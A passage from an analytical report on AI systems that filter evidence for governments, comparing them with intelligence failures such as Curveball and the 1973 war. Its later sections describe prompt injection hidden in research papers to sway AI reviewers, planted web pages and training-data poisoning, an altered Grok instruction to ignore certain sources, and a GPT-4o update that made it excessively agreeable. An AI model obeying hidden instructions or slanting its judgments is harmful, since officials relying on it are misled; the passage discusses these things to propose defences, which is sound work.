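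Neither arrangement corrects a mistaken score unless somebody reads some low-scoring items. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proposes that AI systems that learn only from the actions they choose to carry out should give every option some minimum chance of selection. Adding randomness only among the options above the threshold doesn't help, because those below it still have no chance.

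An agency could check what the filter leaves out by reserving a few places in each day's reading for items picked at random from those it rejected. If an official reads 100 items a day, five such items would take 5% of the official's time and provide 300 checks in 60 days. They should look like all the others, because an official who knew that an item had a low score might judge it less favourably.

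Outright exclusion makes more sense for exact duplicates, advertising and files that could damage the agency's computers. Even then, the agency should keep a record of what it excluded so that auditors can sample it.

### Proposals for intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts face both problems, since AI now sorts what they read and drafts some of what they write. Proposals published in June 2026 for American intelligence agencies would require analysts to say which parts of an assessment came from AI and to describe the prompts they used. Agencies would train analysts to question confident, fluent text, and would use several models alongside human judgment so that analysts don't all reach the same answer. They would also protect formal ways of dissenting, keep audit logs, and review AI-based judgments that turned out to be wrong.

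Most of these measures deal with what AI adds to an assessment. Readers can't tell from a label on an AI-written paragraph which reports the AI left out. The logs could help if they recorded every rejected item, its score and the version of the filter that rejected it. An agency that failed to foresee an event could then search the rejected items for early reports of it. Such a search can find a single crucial report that a random sample would almost certainly miss, but only after the harm has occurred.

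## What intelligence failures show about relying on one channel

Governments relied on narrow channels of evidence long before they had AI. When such a channel fails badly enough, official investigators may read the reports that analysts dismissed and question those analysts. Few audits of an AI filter are that thorough. But governments don't set up commissions to study estimates that turned out right, so these inquiries can show how a channel fails but not how often.

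### Curveball

In a National Intelligence Estimate for policymakers in October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and already had chemical and biological weapons. Investigators who searched the country after the March 2003 invasion found no active nuclear programme and no substantial stockpiles. President Bush asked the WMD Commission to explain the mistake, and its *Case Study* (2005) traces the evidence from its sources to the president.

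The judgment about Iraq's biological weapons depended mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. The National Security Archive identifies him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. That service passed its notes to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which sent almost 100 reports to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign intelligence service wouldn't let the Americans question him directly.

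The Pentagon's service saw itself as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether Curveball was credible. But the analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible. They decided it was, and the estimate described him as "credible". An ordinary reader would take that to mean that somebody had checked the man as well as his story.

Official statements about the weapons became steadily firmer:

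| Date | What officials told policymakers |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons ("high confidence") |

Very little new evidence about the mobile factories arrived after September 2001. The caveats simply dropped out as one document drew on another.

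Doubts about Curveball spread much less widely than his reports. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route the mobile factories supposedly used. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another service warned that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he reported. Biological weapons analysts at the CIA saw such warnings, but the CIA didn't share its operational messages about him with analysts at other agencies.

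That autumn, a representative of the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed other sources supported the judgment. In December one of his managers argued with the CIA's biological weapons analyst over whether to rely on Curveball, and an aide to the agency's deputy director wrote a summary that played down the doubts. The WMD Commission concluded that the criticism grew less pointed when people put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy. Senior officials remember these events differently, but nobody told the secretary of state, Colin Powell, about the doubts before he presented the claim to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

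Raising doubts could also hurt an analyst's career. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a think tank, highlighted the commission's account of two CIA analysts who lost their posts for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability.

### One source that looked like several

The estimate attributed its claim about the mobile factories to multiple sources. There were four, but three had supplied only one report each. One of the three later withdrew his story. Another, put forward by an Iraqi exile group, was already a known fabricator when the agencies wrote the estimate.

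The Pentagon's service had issued a warning about this fabricator in May 2002, but it neither recalled his report nor attached the warning to it. Analysts therefore had to remember the warning and recognise the report as his. His claim was back in use by July, and it appeared in both the estimate and Powell's speech. A Pentagon official who knew about the warning attended the meetings to prepare the speech, but didn't realise the claim came from the fabricator.

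Circular reporting occurs when a claim reaches analysts again by another route and looks like independent confirmation. Something similar happened after the invasion, when troops found two trailers that the CIA presented as probable mobile weapons factories. Curveball looked at photographs and picked out parts that he said resembled those he had described. The trailers then seemed to confirm his account, although his word was part of the evidence for the CIA's reading of them. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

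Several reports can also rely on the same bad document. A foreign service sent the CIA three reports about Iraq buying uranium from Niger, all based on forgeries. One of the forged documents described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The State Department's intelligence bureau questioned the documents in October 2002, but the CIA took months to examine them properly.

British intelligence had similar problems. Britain's Iraq Inquiry cites the 2004 Butler Review's finding that two sources had produced about two-thirds of the relevant reports circulated in 2002. One had reported accurately on some subjects, but on weapons stocks he could only repeat what others in Baghdad told him. Officials also withheld a key report from Dr Jones, a Defence Intelligence expert, and his staff. The Inquiry notes that Jones and his staff were among the few people who could have judged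 the report's technical reliability. In July 2003, Britain's foreign intelligence service, SIS, withdrew two of its September 2002 reports, and their alleged source told SIS that he had never provided the information.

Information can also change as it passes along a chain. The Independent's *How 'patchy' intelligence became proof Saddam possessed WMD* quotes Butler's conclusion that if SIS had been able to speak directly to the source on the mobile factories, the main evidence that Iraq had recently made biological agents "would not have existed". The dossier that was then published, according to Butler's report, left readers with the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than the government had (quoted in PBS, 2004).

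### Judgments built on judgments

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes another way doubts disappeared, which it calls layering. The agencies estimated that Iraq had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons agents, much of it made in the past year. This estimate depended largely on a judgment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons that spring, which in turn depended on a judgment that a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.

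If each of three such steps is 80% likely to be right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole chain is only 51% likely to be right. An analyst who treats the earlier steps as facts will report 80%.

Analysts also found reasons to discount evidence against their view. The WMD Commission quotes a CIA memorandum arguing that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". Suppose analysts think it 80% likely that the factories exist and expect each search to have a 90% chance of missing them. If the searches are independent, ten failures should lower the probability to about 58%, because a search is slightly more likely to find nothing if the factories don't exist. Better concealment would make the drop smaller, but the failed searches still wouldn't be evidence that the factories exist.

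### Several agencies, and still a wrong answer

Reliance on a single channel explains the nuclear judgment less well. That judgment depended mainly on why Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes, and the agencies openly disagreed about that. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the NSA and the agency that analyses satellite imagery thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's nuclear experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were for rockets.

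The minority was right about the tubes, which had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The State Department's bureau also dissented from the overall conclusion, seeing at most a limited effort to rebuild the nuclear programme. The Energy Department, though right about the tubes, wrongly accepted that conclusion, partly because of the reports about Niger, to which the other agencies gave little weight.

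The agencies were also less independent than one would expect from their number. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that they shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The CIA tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department. A CIA analyst explained, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." The CIA also gave outside contractors one day to study the question, using only information it supplied. Its director also headed the whole intelligence community, which helped CIA analysts control what policymakers saw.

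Adding agencies therefore helped less than it would have if their judgments had been independent. But the estimate included the dissent, so readers could see that the experts disagreed. A single filter that gave the tubes one score would have hidden that disagreement.

Other causes had little to do with the number of channels. The Americans had no human source in Iraq reporting on its weapons after 1998. They had badly underestimated Iraq's programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and didn't want to repeat the mistake. They also prepared the estimate in under three weeks. Without Curveball, the Americans would have had little evidence of mobile factories, but analysts would probably still have suspected Iraq of hiding weapons.

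### Israel in 1973

Israel came much closer to having a single filter in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked on Yom Kippur. According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, only the army's intelligence branch assessed intelligence. The chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet all received the same estimate.

The branch followed a theory that became known as "the conception", which held that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. The second assumption depended on the first, so a mistake about Egypt also made an all-out Syrian attack look unlikely.

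Many warnings came in during the days before the war, and Egypt and Syria massed forces on an unprecedented scale. The branch explained Syria's deployment as defensive and Egypt's as an exercise. Even on 5 October, when analysts had begun to have doubts, it still rated war as "low probability" or lower. At about 4.30 the next morning its director, Eli Zeira, warned that war would begin at 18.00, but it began at about 14.00.

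Belief in the theory also made the branch less likely to test it. The commission criticised Zeira for not using other means he had that might have revealed more. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* describes a letter in which Zeira's assistant wrote that Zeira had ordered a delay in circulating dramatic intelligence gathered that night. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, testified that he had "never once heard an estimate that disputed" Zeira's, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*.

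Israel had already had a chance to add other sources of intelligence analysis. According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, nobody acted on a report on the intelligence services that Yigael Yadin, a former chief of staff, had co-written a decade before the war. Yadin later sat on the Agranat Commission. He wanted the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and the Foreign Ministry to have their own research staffs and give second opinions.

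A second opinion might have prompted an earlier call-up, but some mistakes had other causes. The commission held that the chief of staff, David Elazar, should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week based on the information he already had. Commanders also deployed tanks poorly along the Suez Canal even after the warning.

One of the most serious mistakes came from trusting the channel too much. Zeira had assured the army that he could always give enough warning to call up the reserves, so it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts without them.

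### Israel on 7 October 2023

When Hamas attacked from Gaza in 2023, Israel had more than one channel watching the territory, Military Intelligence and Shin Bet, the domestic security service. The military published its main findings on the attack in February 2025, and Shin Bet summarised its own inquiry the following month. Both services had obtained Hamas's plans for a mass assault years earlier, but neither had treated them as a realistic threat. The military's inquiry traced this to a belief that Hamas was deterred and didn't want a full-scale war.

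There were also signs the night before the attack, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Hamas fighters' phones. Officers discussed these signs, which no filter had hidden from them, and settled on less alarming explanations. A panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the military's investigations in November 2025 and likewise found that the army had failed to give warning despite having high-quality intelligence.

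The two services shared a reliance on technical collection, such as intercepted communications, as well as an assumption. Shin Bet acknowledged how hard it had been to run human agents in Gaza, which made Israel more dependent on technical collection. If Hamas's leaders didn't discuss their decisions by phone, a second team reading the same intercepts would have missed them too. The military's inquiry also criticised the military's confidence that intelligence would give early warning, the same confidence that had left the army without a proper plan in 1973.

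Better intelligence wouldn't have prevented everything that went wrong that day. The army had few troops on the border, relied heavily on the fence, and gave Iran and Hezbollah priority over Gaza. Both services were investigating themselves, so their accounts of who was to blame deserve some caution.

### Betts's case against a cure

Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that no reorganisation can prevent failures like these, because evidence is ambiguous, reforms fade, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. The usual remedies either are impractical or create new problems while solving old ones.

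False alarms can make it harder to challenge intelligence officers' assessments. In May 1973, Israel's commanders thought an attack was more likely than they would that October. No attack came in May, and David Elazar, the military chief of staff, lost credibility because he had been wrong. He later complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers.

An analyst who never raises the alarm can seem reliable while missing the events that matter most. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming, and said he "was only wrong twice". By that count he was right about 96% of the time, but he missed both world wars.

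Different failures can also call for opposite remedies. In 1973 officials ignored raw warnings because finished assessments contradicted them. A US Senate committee found that decision-makers' preference for the latest raw reports over finished analysis contributed to the failure in the 1974 Cyprus crisis. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) cites another example from a later book by Betts. Overseers wanted tighter limits on who could see sensitive reports after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames turned out to be spying for Moscow, but the main recommendation after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was to share more.

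Betts makes a strong case against expecting a cure for intelligence failures, but some remedies avoid such painful trade-offs. Attaching a warning to a fabricator's report takes almost no effort and raises no false alarms. Betts also blamed major failures mainly on leaders' psychology, which doesn't explain the Curveball case well. Powell spent days trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech, but the doubts about Curveball never reached him.

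### Do the remedies work?

After 1973 Israel's Foreign Ministry set up a research department, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. But Betts noted that the United States also failed to foresee the 1973 war, even though it already had equivalents of the reforms proposed for Israel, including a civilian intelligence agency and a central office for estimates. American analysts could draw on Israeli assessments, however, so the American case may not have been a fully independent test of those reforms.

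Competing analysis has another weakness. Betts pointed out that giving every side equal resources strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones, and that non-expert leaders struggle to judge between experts who disagree. The dispute over the tubes was an example.

Israeli Military Intelligence also set up a devil's-advocate unit, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. The unit existed when Hamas surprised Israel in 2023, and Israeli media have reported that it warned of a possible escalation by Hamas in the weeks before the attack. This failure shows that an official dissenter can be heard and ignored, though it can't show how many mistakes the unit prevented in fifty years.

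When a unit objects to every estimate, its objection gives leaders no information, because it would object whether the estimate was right or wrong. Leaders have to weigh the argument itself, which takes time. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate. The CIA's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts how the United States tried to create its own devil's-advocate programme after 1973. By 2002 its agencies had several methods for challenging assumptions, but the Senate committee found that nobody had used them on Iraq.

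Structured techniques are meant to make analysts challenge their own thinking. A veteran analyst quoted in the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* took some 20 years to appreciate them fully and came to regard them as insurance against unaided judgment. Experimental support is weaker. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without the analysis of competing hypotheses, a well-known technique that compares each piece of evidence with every explanation. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, and signs that it might increase inconsistency and error.

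American agencies now have written standards as well. Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Under the directive, analysts should also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. Directive 206 requires them to cite their sources and encourages them to summarize those sources' strengths and weaknesses.

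These rules address several of the faults in the Iraq estimate. Powell would have learned from an honest source summary that nearly all the reports on mobile factories came from one man whom the CIA had been unable to question. But the summary would have included the doubts only if somebody had passed them on.

It is also difficult to check whether analysts follow the Directive 203 standards. Marcoci, Burgman, Kruger and colleagues (2019) found in *Better Together* that individual raters applied them inconsistently, though combining several raters' scores helped. It is harder to judge whether the standards have made estimates more accurate, since most estimates remain secret.

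### From analysts to an AI filter

The most direct parallel with AI filtering is the loss of caveats. A model that summarises "one source, unconfirmed" as "Iraq is producing" drops the caveat, as officials did in the later assessments, and a second model summarising that output would have no caveat to include. A credibility score raises a similar problem if it measures only whether a story is plausible, as the word "credible" did in the estimate.

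An AI filter could handle retractions better than the agencies did, but only if it records which sources each summary used. When an agency issues a fabrication notice, the filter could then flag every document that relies on the fabricator. In 2005 the WMD Commission complained that American agencies still had no electronic way to track which sources their finished papers relied on.

Repetition may be a greater danger for AI, because language models strongly favoured repeated text in earlier tests. Suppose a claim starts with even odds, and a report of it is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports raise its probability to 89%. Three reports, or even a hundred, from one man repeating himself should raise it only to 67%.

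A filter that marks reports down for contradicting official assessments has something like the conception built in. Israeli analysts could see the warnings and change their minds, as Zeira did on the last morning. If an AI filter rejected such warnings at triage, analysts would not see them and so could not reconsider them.

Most of the crucial information in these cases reached analysts, who misjudged it. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about triage, where AI discards most of what arrives, than about AI that rates and summarises evidence.

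Some of the human causes, such as career worries and late-night fatigue, have no direct equivalent in software, although the people who configure a model might face political pressure. But human institutions also produced the dissent. The State Department's bureau and the CIA division that distrusted Curveball had their own staff and information, which ten copies of one model lack.

Auditors can remove a source from an AI filter's evidence, run the filter again and see how much of the conclusion still holds, a test no inquiry could run on people. In 2002 that test would have shown the division chief at once that Curveball was the main source for the claim about mobile factories.

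## Who could steer the filter

Any party with an interest in what officials read, such as a foreign government, a company under investigation or the party in power, has a reason to influence the filter that determines it. Capture occurs when such a party gains control or lasting influence over the filter. Outsiders can plant material for it to read, the supplier can alter the model or its instructions, and the government that owns the filter can redefine what counts as reliable.

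### Planted web pages

Developers train a language model on huge collections of other people's text, and once it is in use it may search the web or receive documents to assess. A page planted for search can affect an answer the same day, but only until somebody removes it. Text planted in the training data may take months to have an effect, but the effect can last until developers train a new model.

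In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of planted documents needed to give a model a hidden fault stayed roughly constant as models and their training data grew. An attacker may therefore not need to supply a fixed share of the text on the internet. But the fault only made the models produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. Making a model report an invented event as real may be much harder, because true accounts would compete with the false one.

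The Pravda network may be the largest attempt to influence chatbots with planted pages. It consists of well over a hundred websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign interference, exposed part of it in February 2024. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because few people visit the sites, the group suggested that they might be aimed at AI models.

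NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim neutrally, then with a leading question, then as someone trying to produce propaganda. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of the 450 responses.

That August, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the scale of the effect in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, only 5% of responses repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to sites in the network, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. Most of these references were in responses about obscure topics that reliable outlets hadn't covered. The researchers therefore blamed "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little except propaganda, and saw little evidence that anyone had successfully manipulated the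 models.

Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network was spreading, and two-thirds of its prompts steered the chatbot towards them. Its test also can't show that the network caused the errors. About 150 responses repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to the network's articles, and the same claims also circulate in Russian state media.

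The lower figure is the better guide to what an ordinary user will see. It is less reassuring for an evidence filter, because there is a data void at first around a new outbreak or a coup in a small country. If the only detailed account online comes from a propaganda site, a filter that looks for supporting evidence will find that evidence there. These tests also measured only whether chatbots accepted false claims. An attacker could do as much damage by getting a filter to reject true ones, for instance by surrounding an accurate report with false denials.

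The simplest defence is to let the filter search only approved sources. This would exclude the Pravda network, but also a village newsletter that nobody has approved yet. An agency could instead let the filter read everything and trace each claim to its origin, so that a thousand copies of an article count as one source. This is especially important because models tend to favour repeated text. Buying several models is only a partial defence. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that it took fewer separate attacks to fool a group of models when developers had trained them on one model's outputs.

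### Instructions hidden in documents

An outsider can also steer the filter by writing instructions into a document it will assess, a technique called prompt injection. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the document as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in the document as an instruction.

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers, mostly in computer science, by authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, written in white or tiny letters that a human reader wouldn't notice, were meant to make AI reviewers give a favourable review. One professor defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules. An author at another university called it inappropriate and said their paper would be withdrawn from a conference.

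Nobody knows whether those instructions changed any real decision. That September, Janis Keuper had a range of models review papers from a 2024 conference and found that simple hidden instructions could push acceptance rates as high as 100%. But many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of the papers without them, so the instructions could raise those models' rates only slightly. Newer models may resist such tricks better, though attackers can also try subtler ones.

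The hidden text in those papers was meant to get them accepted, which for an evidence filter would be a wrong acceptance. The defence must also avoid causing wrong rejections. If a filter automatically discarded any document with hidden text, an enemy could get a genuine report rejected by circulating a tampered copy of it. Stripping out the text that human readers can't see, scoring the rest and telling a person about the tampering is safer. The model that reads outside documents should also have no power to change its own settings or delete anything.

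### The supplier's control

The supplier can change the filter directly, while outsiders must first get past its defences. The supplier can train the model differently, edit the standing instructions the model receives with every request, or replace one version with another under the same name.

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that required it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

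Users spotted the change quickly because the answers were public and absurd. An earlier change to Grok was closer to what a captured filter would do. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. It had produced no strange outbursts, and users found it only because Grok displayed some of its reasoning, which an official reading a list of accepted reports would not see.

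xAI's new safeguards didn't prevent another failure. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public replies, and xAI blamed an update to the software around the model that had been active for 16 hours. Publishing the instructions did help outsiders, who could read a recently added line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. But it couldn't show them changes in training or in other software.

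A supplier can also shift a model's judgment unintentionally. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) discusses an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, after the company began using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a new way. OpenAI admitted it had no specific test for this before release. A filter with the same fault might rate evidence higher when it supported what the official using it seemed to believe.

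No supplier is publicly known to have secretly slanted a government's filter, and Grok's failures took place on a social network. But outsiders would have trouble detecting such slanting. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the public doesn't know how the versions sold to the US government differ from the ordinary ones. The agency is best placed to detect changes that slant the filter, if it stays on one version and reruns a private set of test reports whenever the supplier proposes a change.

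### When a government depends on one supplier

A supplier that a government can't easily replace has power even if it never changes the settings, because it can refuse to allow certain uses. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on contract terms that would bar the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of US citizens and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the models available for "all lawful purposes". After negotiations failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

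The military already used Claude to sort and analyse information in the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs for the Pentagon, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on the BBC's. The Pentagon missed its end-of-August target for removing Anthropic's products because Claude was built into so many systems, but it had stopped using the products by early October.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. By then the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s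 AI*). Palantir sells the system and has an interest in showing that customers can switch models easily. Michael said users liked ChatGPT better and found Grok faster, but this doesn't show whether the new models reject the same reports as the old one.

The all-agency ban is no longer in force. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked it early in the case and ruled against the government on 27 August. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* says the ruling permanently bars the government from enforcing the measures. In October the General Services Administration negotiated a 40% discount on Claude for federal agencies, and Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that use by civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year.

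The Pentagon's own ban stands for now. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but it hadn't decided by 20 November.

The two courts disagreed about whether the government had good reason to fear its supplier. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the appeals court held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. In the other court, Judge Lin found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" and thought the government wanted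 to make an example of a critic. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying its actions "slim".

The government's lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If that is true, it is also true of the models that replaced Claude. The government would then have to trust its suppliers, and would have reason to choose the ones that agree with it.

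CIA deputy director Michael Ellis gave another reason to diversify in April, when he said the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain its use of AI, Government Executive reported. Price can also tie agencies to suppliers. Anthropic first offered Claude to agencies for $1 per user. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) notes that agencies now have to deal with their dependence on such promotional prices. The new deal charges for use, which makes costs harder to predict, but requires no minimum purchase, so an agency could fairly cheaply keep a second supplier for a small share of its work.

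### The government defines neutral

A government that protects its filter from suppliers and foreign powers still has to decide how the filter should assess evidence. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, which includes stating uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The models must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

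The administration cited among its reasons that Google's image generator had changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and America's founders. The order applies to what the government buys, and it lets suppliers build in ideological judgments if users ask for them or can readily see them. Suppliers can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions, without revealing its weights.

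The administration's complaint has some merit, since the models that Loru and colleagues tested were harsher on reliable right-leaning news outlets than on others. A buyer that cares about evidence should want suppliers to fix that difference.

But the order defines DEI partly by a list of ideas that includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are subjects of research as well as political argument. A supplier worried about losing its contract might prefer a model that gave a low rating to a sound study of discrimination in mortgage lending, even though the order also requires scientific accuracy. No public evidence shows that any supplier has done this. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, also recommended removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the government's voluntary guidelines on AI risk.

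China's rules are more explicit. Since August 2023 they have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A ministry that bought a model built for one of those services would get a product shaped by that requirement, even though the rules don't govern the state's own filters.

The White House budget office set out the American procurement terms in a December 2025 memo. Suppliers must provide documents about their models and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Under the executive order, new contracts must also make the supplier pay to decommission a model if the agency ends the contract because the supplier broke the rules and didn't fix the problem.

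Enforcement was weak in the first months. Hickok, whose organisation had complained to the budget office that Grok broke the rules, wrote in March 2026 that the administration had taken no action and was still expanding Grok's use. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Suppliers can evaluate their own models, which Hickok criticises, and users' complaints usually go to the supplier rather than to the government. She also argues that language models have no way of determining whether something is true. That is too strong, since models with good evidence can check many claims quite accurately, but her criticism of self-evaluation doesn't depend on that claim.

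When a rule is vague and weakly enforced, an administration can ignore one supplier's lapses and punish another's, and suppliers will learn which mistakes it punishes. The dispute with Anthropic concerned military uses and relied on different laws, but other suppliers could see how much a dispute with the government might harm them.

### Discrediting evidence without banning it

A ruling party could hide bad news by lowering the filter's reliability ratings for certain sources, without banning any subject. Suppose a filter rejects reports that are more than 20% likely to be unreliable, and it estimates a 15% chance that a charity's report on failures in a welfare programme is unreliable. The party then sets the filter to double the odds of unreliability for "advocacy organisations". The odds rise from 15:85 to 30:85, which raises the probability from 15% to 26%, so the filter now rejects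 the same report.

Demanding more support for some claims can have the same effect. A government could require two independent sources for "contested" claims and then contest every claim that its programmes have failed. If only 30% of those claims have a second source, the filter will drop the other 70%, while uncontested good news will still need only one source.

Each rule sounds reasonable by itself, and sometimes it would be, because some advocacy groups do exaggerate and contested claims often deserve more checking. Politicians have put pressure on human analysts too, but analysts can object, resign or testify to an inquiry. If someone changes a setting in the AI system instead, there is no analyst to report it, so an inquiry would depend on the system having recorded the change.

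Auditors can test for this kind of slant by giving the filter pairs of reports that are identical except for whether the finding favours the government, much as researchers changed single words to test moderation software. If the unfavourable version regularly scores worse, something other than the quality of the evidence is affecting the score. This test can detect a rule that marks down "contested" claims, but not one that marks down advocacy groups, because both versions come from the same source. To detect a rule about sources, auditors would need to compare the filter's ratings of each kind of source with how accurate those sources have been.

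### One target and one defence budget

An attacker gains more by capturing a filter that many agencies share. Suppose influence over one agency's filter is worth $1 million to an attacker and costs $4 million to obtain. Ten separate filters aren't worth attacking, because the attacker would spend $40 million to gain $10 million. If all ten agencies share one filter that is no better defended, the attacker would spend only $4 million for the same gain.

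But ten agencies can also pool their security budgets and hire specialists whom none of them could afford alone. In this example, the shared filter becomes unprofitable to attack if pooling raises the cost of an attack from $4 million to more than $10 million. With separate filters, an attacker who cares about only one agency, such as the one that writes sanctions, might pay far more than $4 million to influence it, and that agency would have only its own budget for defence. And if an attack on one filter also works on most of the others because their models are alike, having ten filters will deter almost no one.

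Insiders, such as a minister or a supplier's engineer, may be able to change a setting with almost no effort, and spending more on protection against hackers won't change that. A shared filter may therefore be easier to defend against outsiders but more dangerous if the people who run it misuse it. Hedden and Raghavan's general defence of monoculture does little to address this risk, because an ensemble also has an operator who can change its settings.

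### Which safeguards help against whom

Version records are the cheapest protection against silent changes. The system should store the model version, instructions, threshold and source list behind every decision, in a place where neither the supplier nor the filter's operators can edit them. Investigators could then find every report that a bad setting had rejected and run those reports again. The records can't show that a recorded setting was unfair, and they are little help against planted web pages, which change the web rather than the filter. Saving a copy of whatever the filter read would help investigators deal with planted pages.

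Publishing the filter's criteria lets scientists, journalists and opposition parties argue about them before they do much damage, but propagandists can also use them to learn what to imitate. This risk is smaller for criteria that are hard to fake, such as a long record of accurate reports, than for style or a professional-looking website. A government could publish its criteria and thresholds but keep its test reports secret. Intelligence agencies would have to withhold more from the public and show that material to a legislative committee.

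Outside auditors can check whether the published rules are the ones in use, if they have access to the live system and the items it rejected. Hickok notes that an earlier budget office memo required independent evaluation when agencies buy AI, while the December memo on language models didn't mention it. Auditors are badly placed to find the faults of a supplier that chose them or a minister who can dismiss them. An audit office that reports to the legislature would be more independent of both, though less so when the minister's party also controls the legislature.

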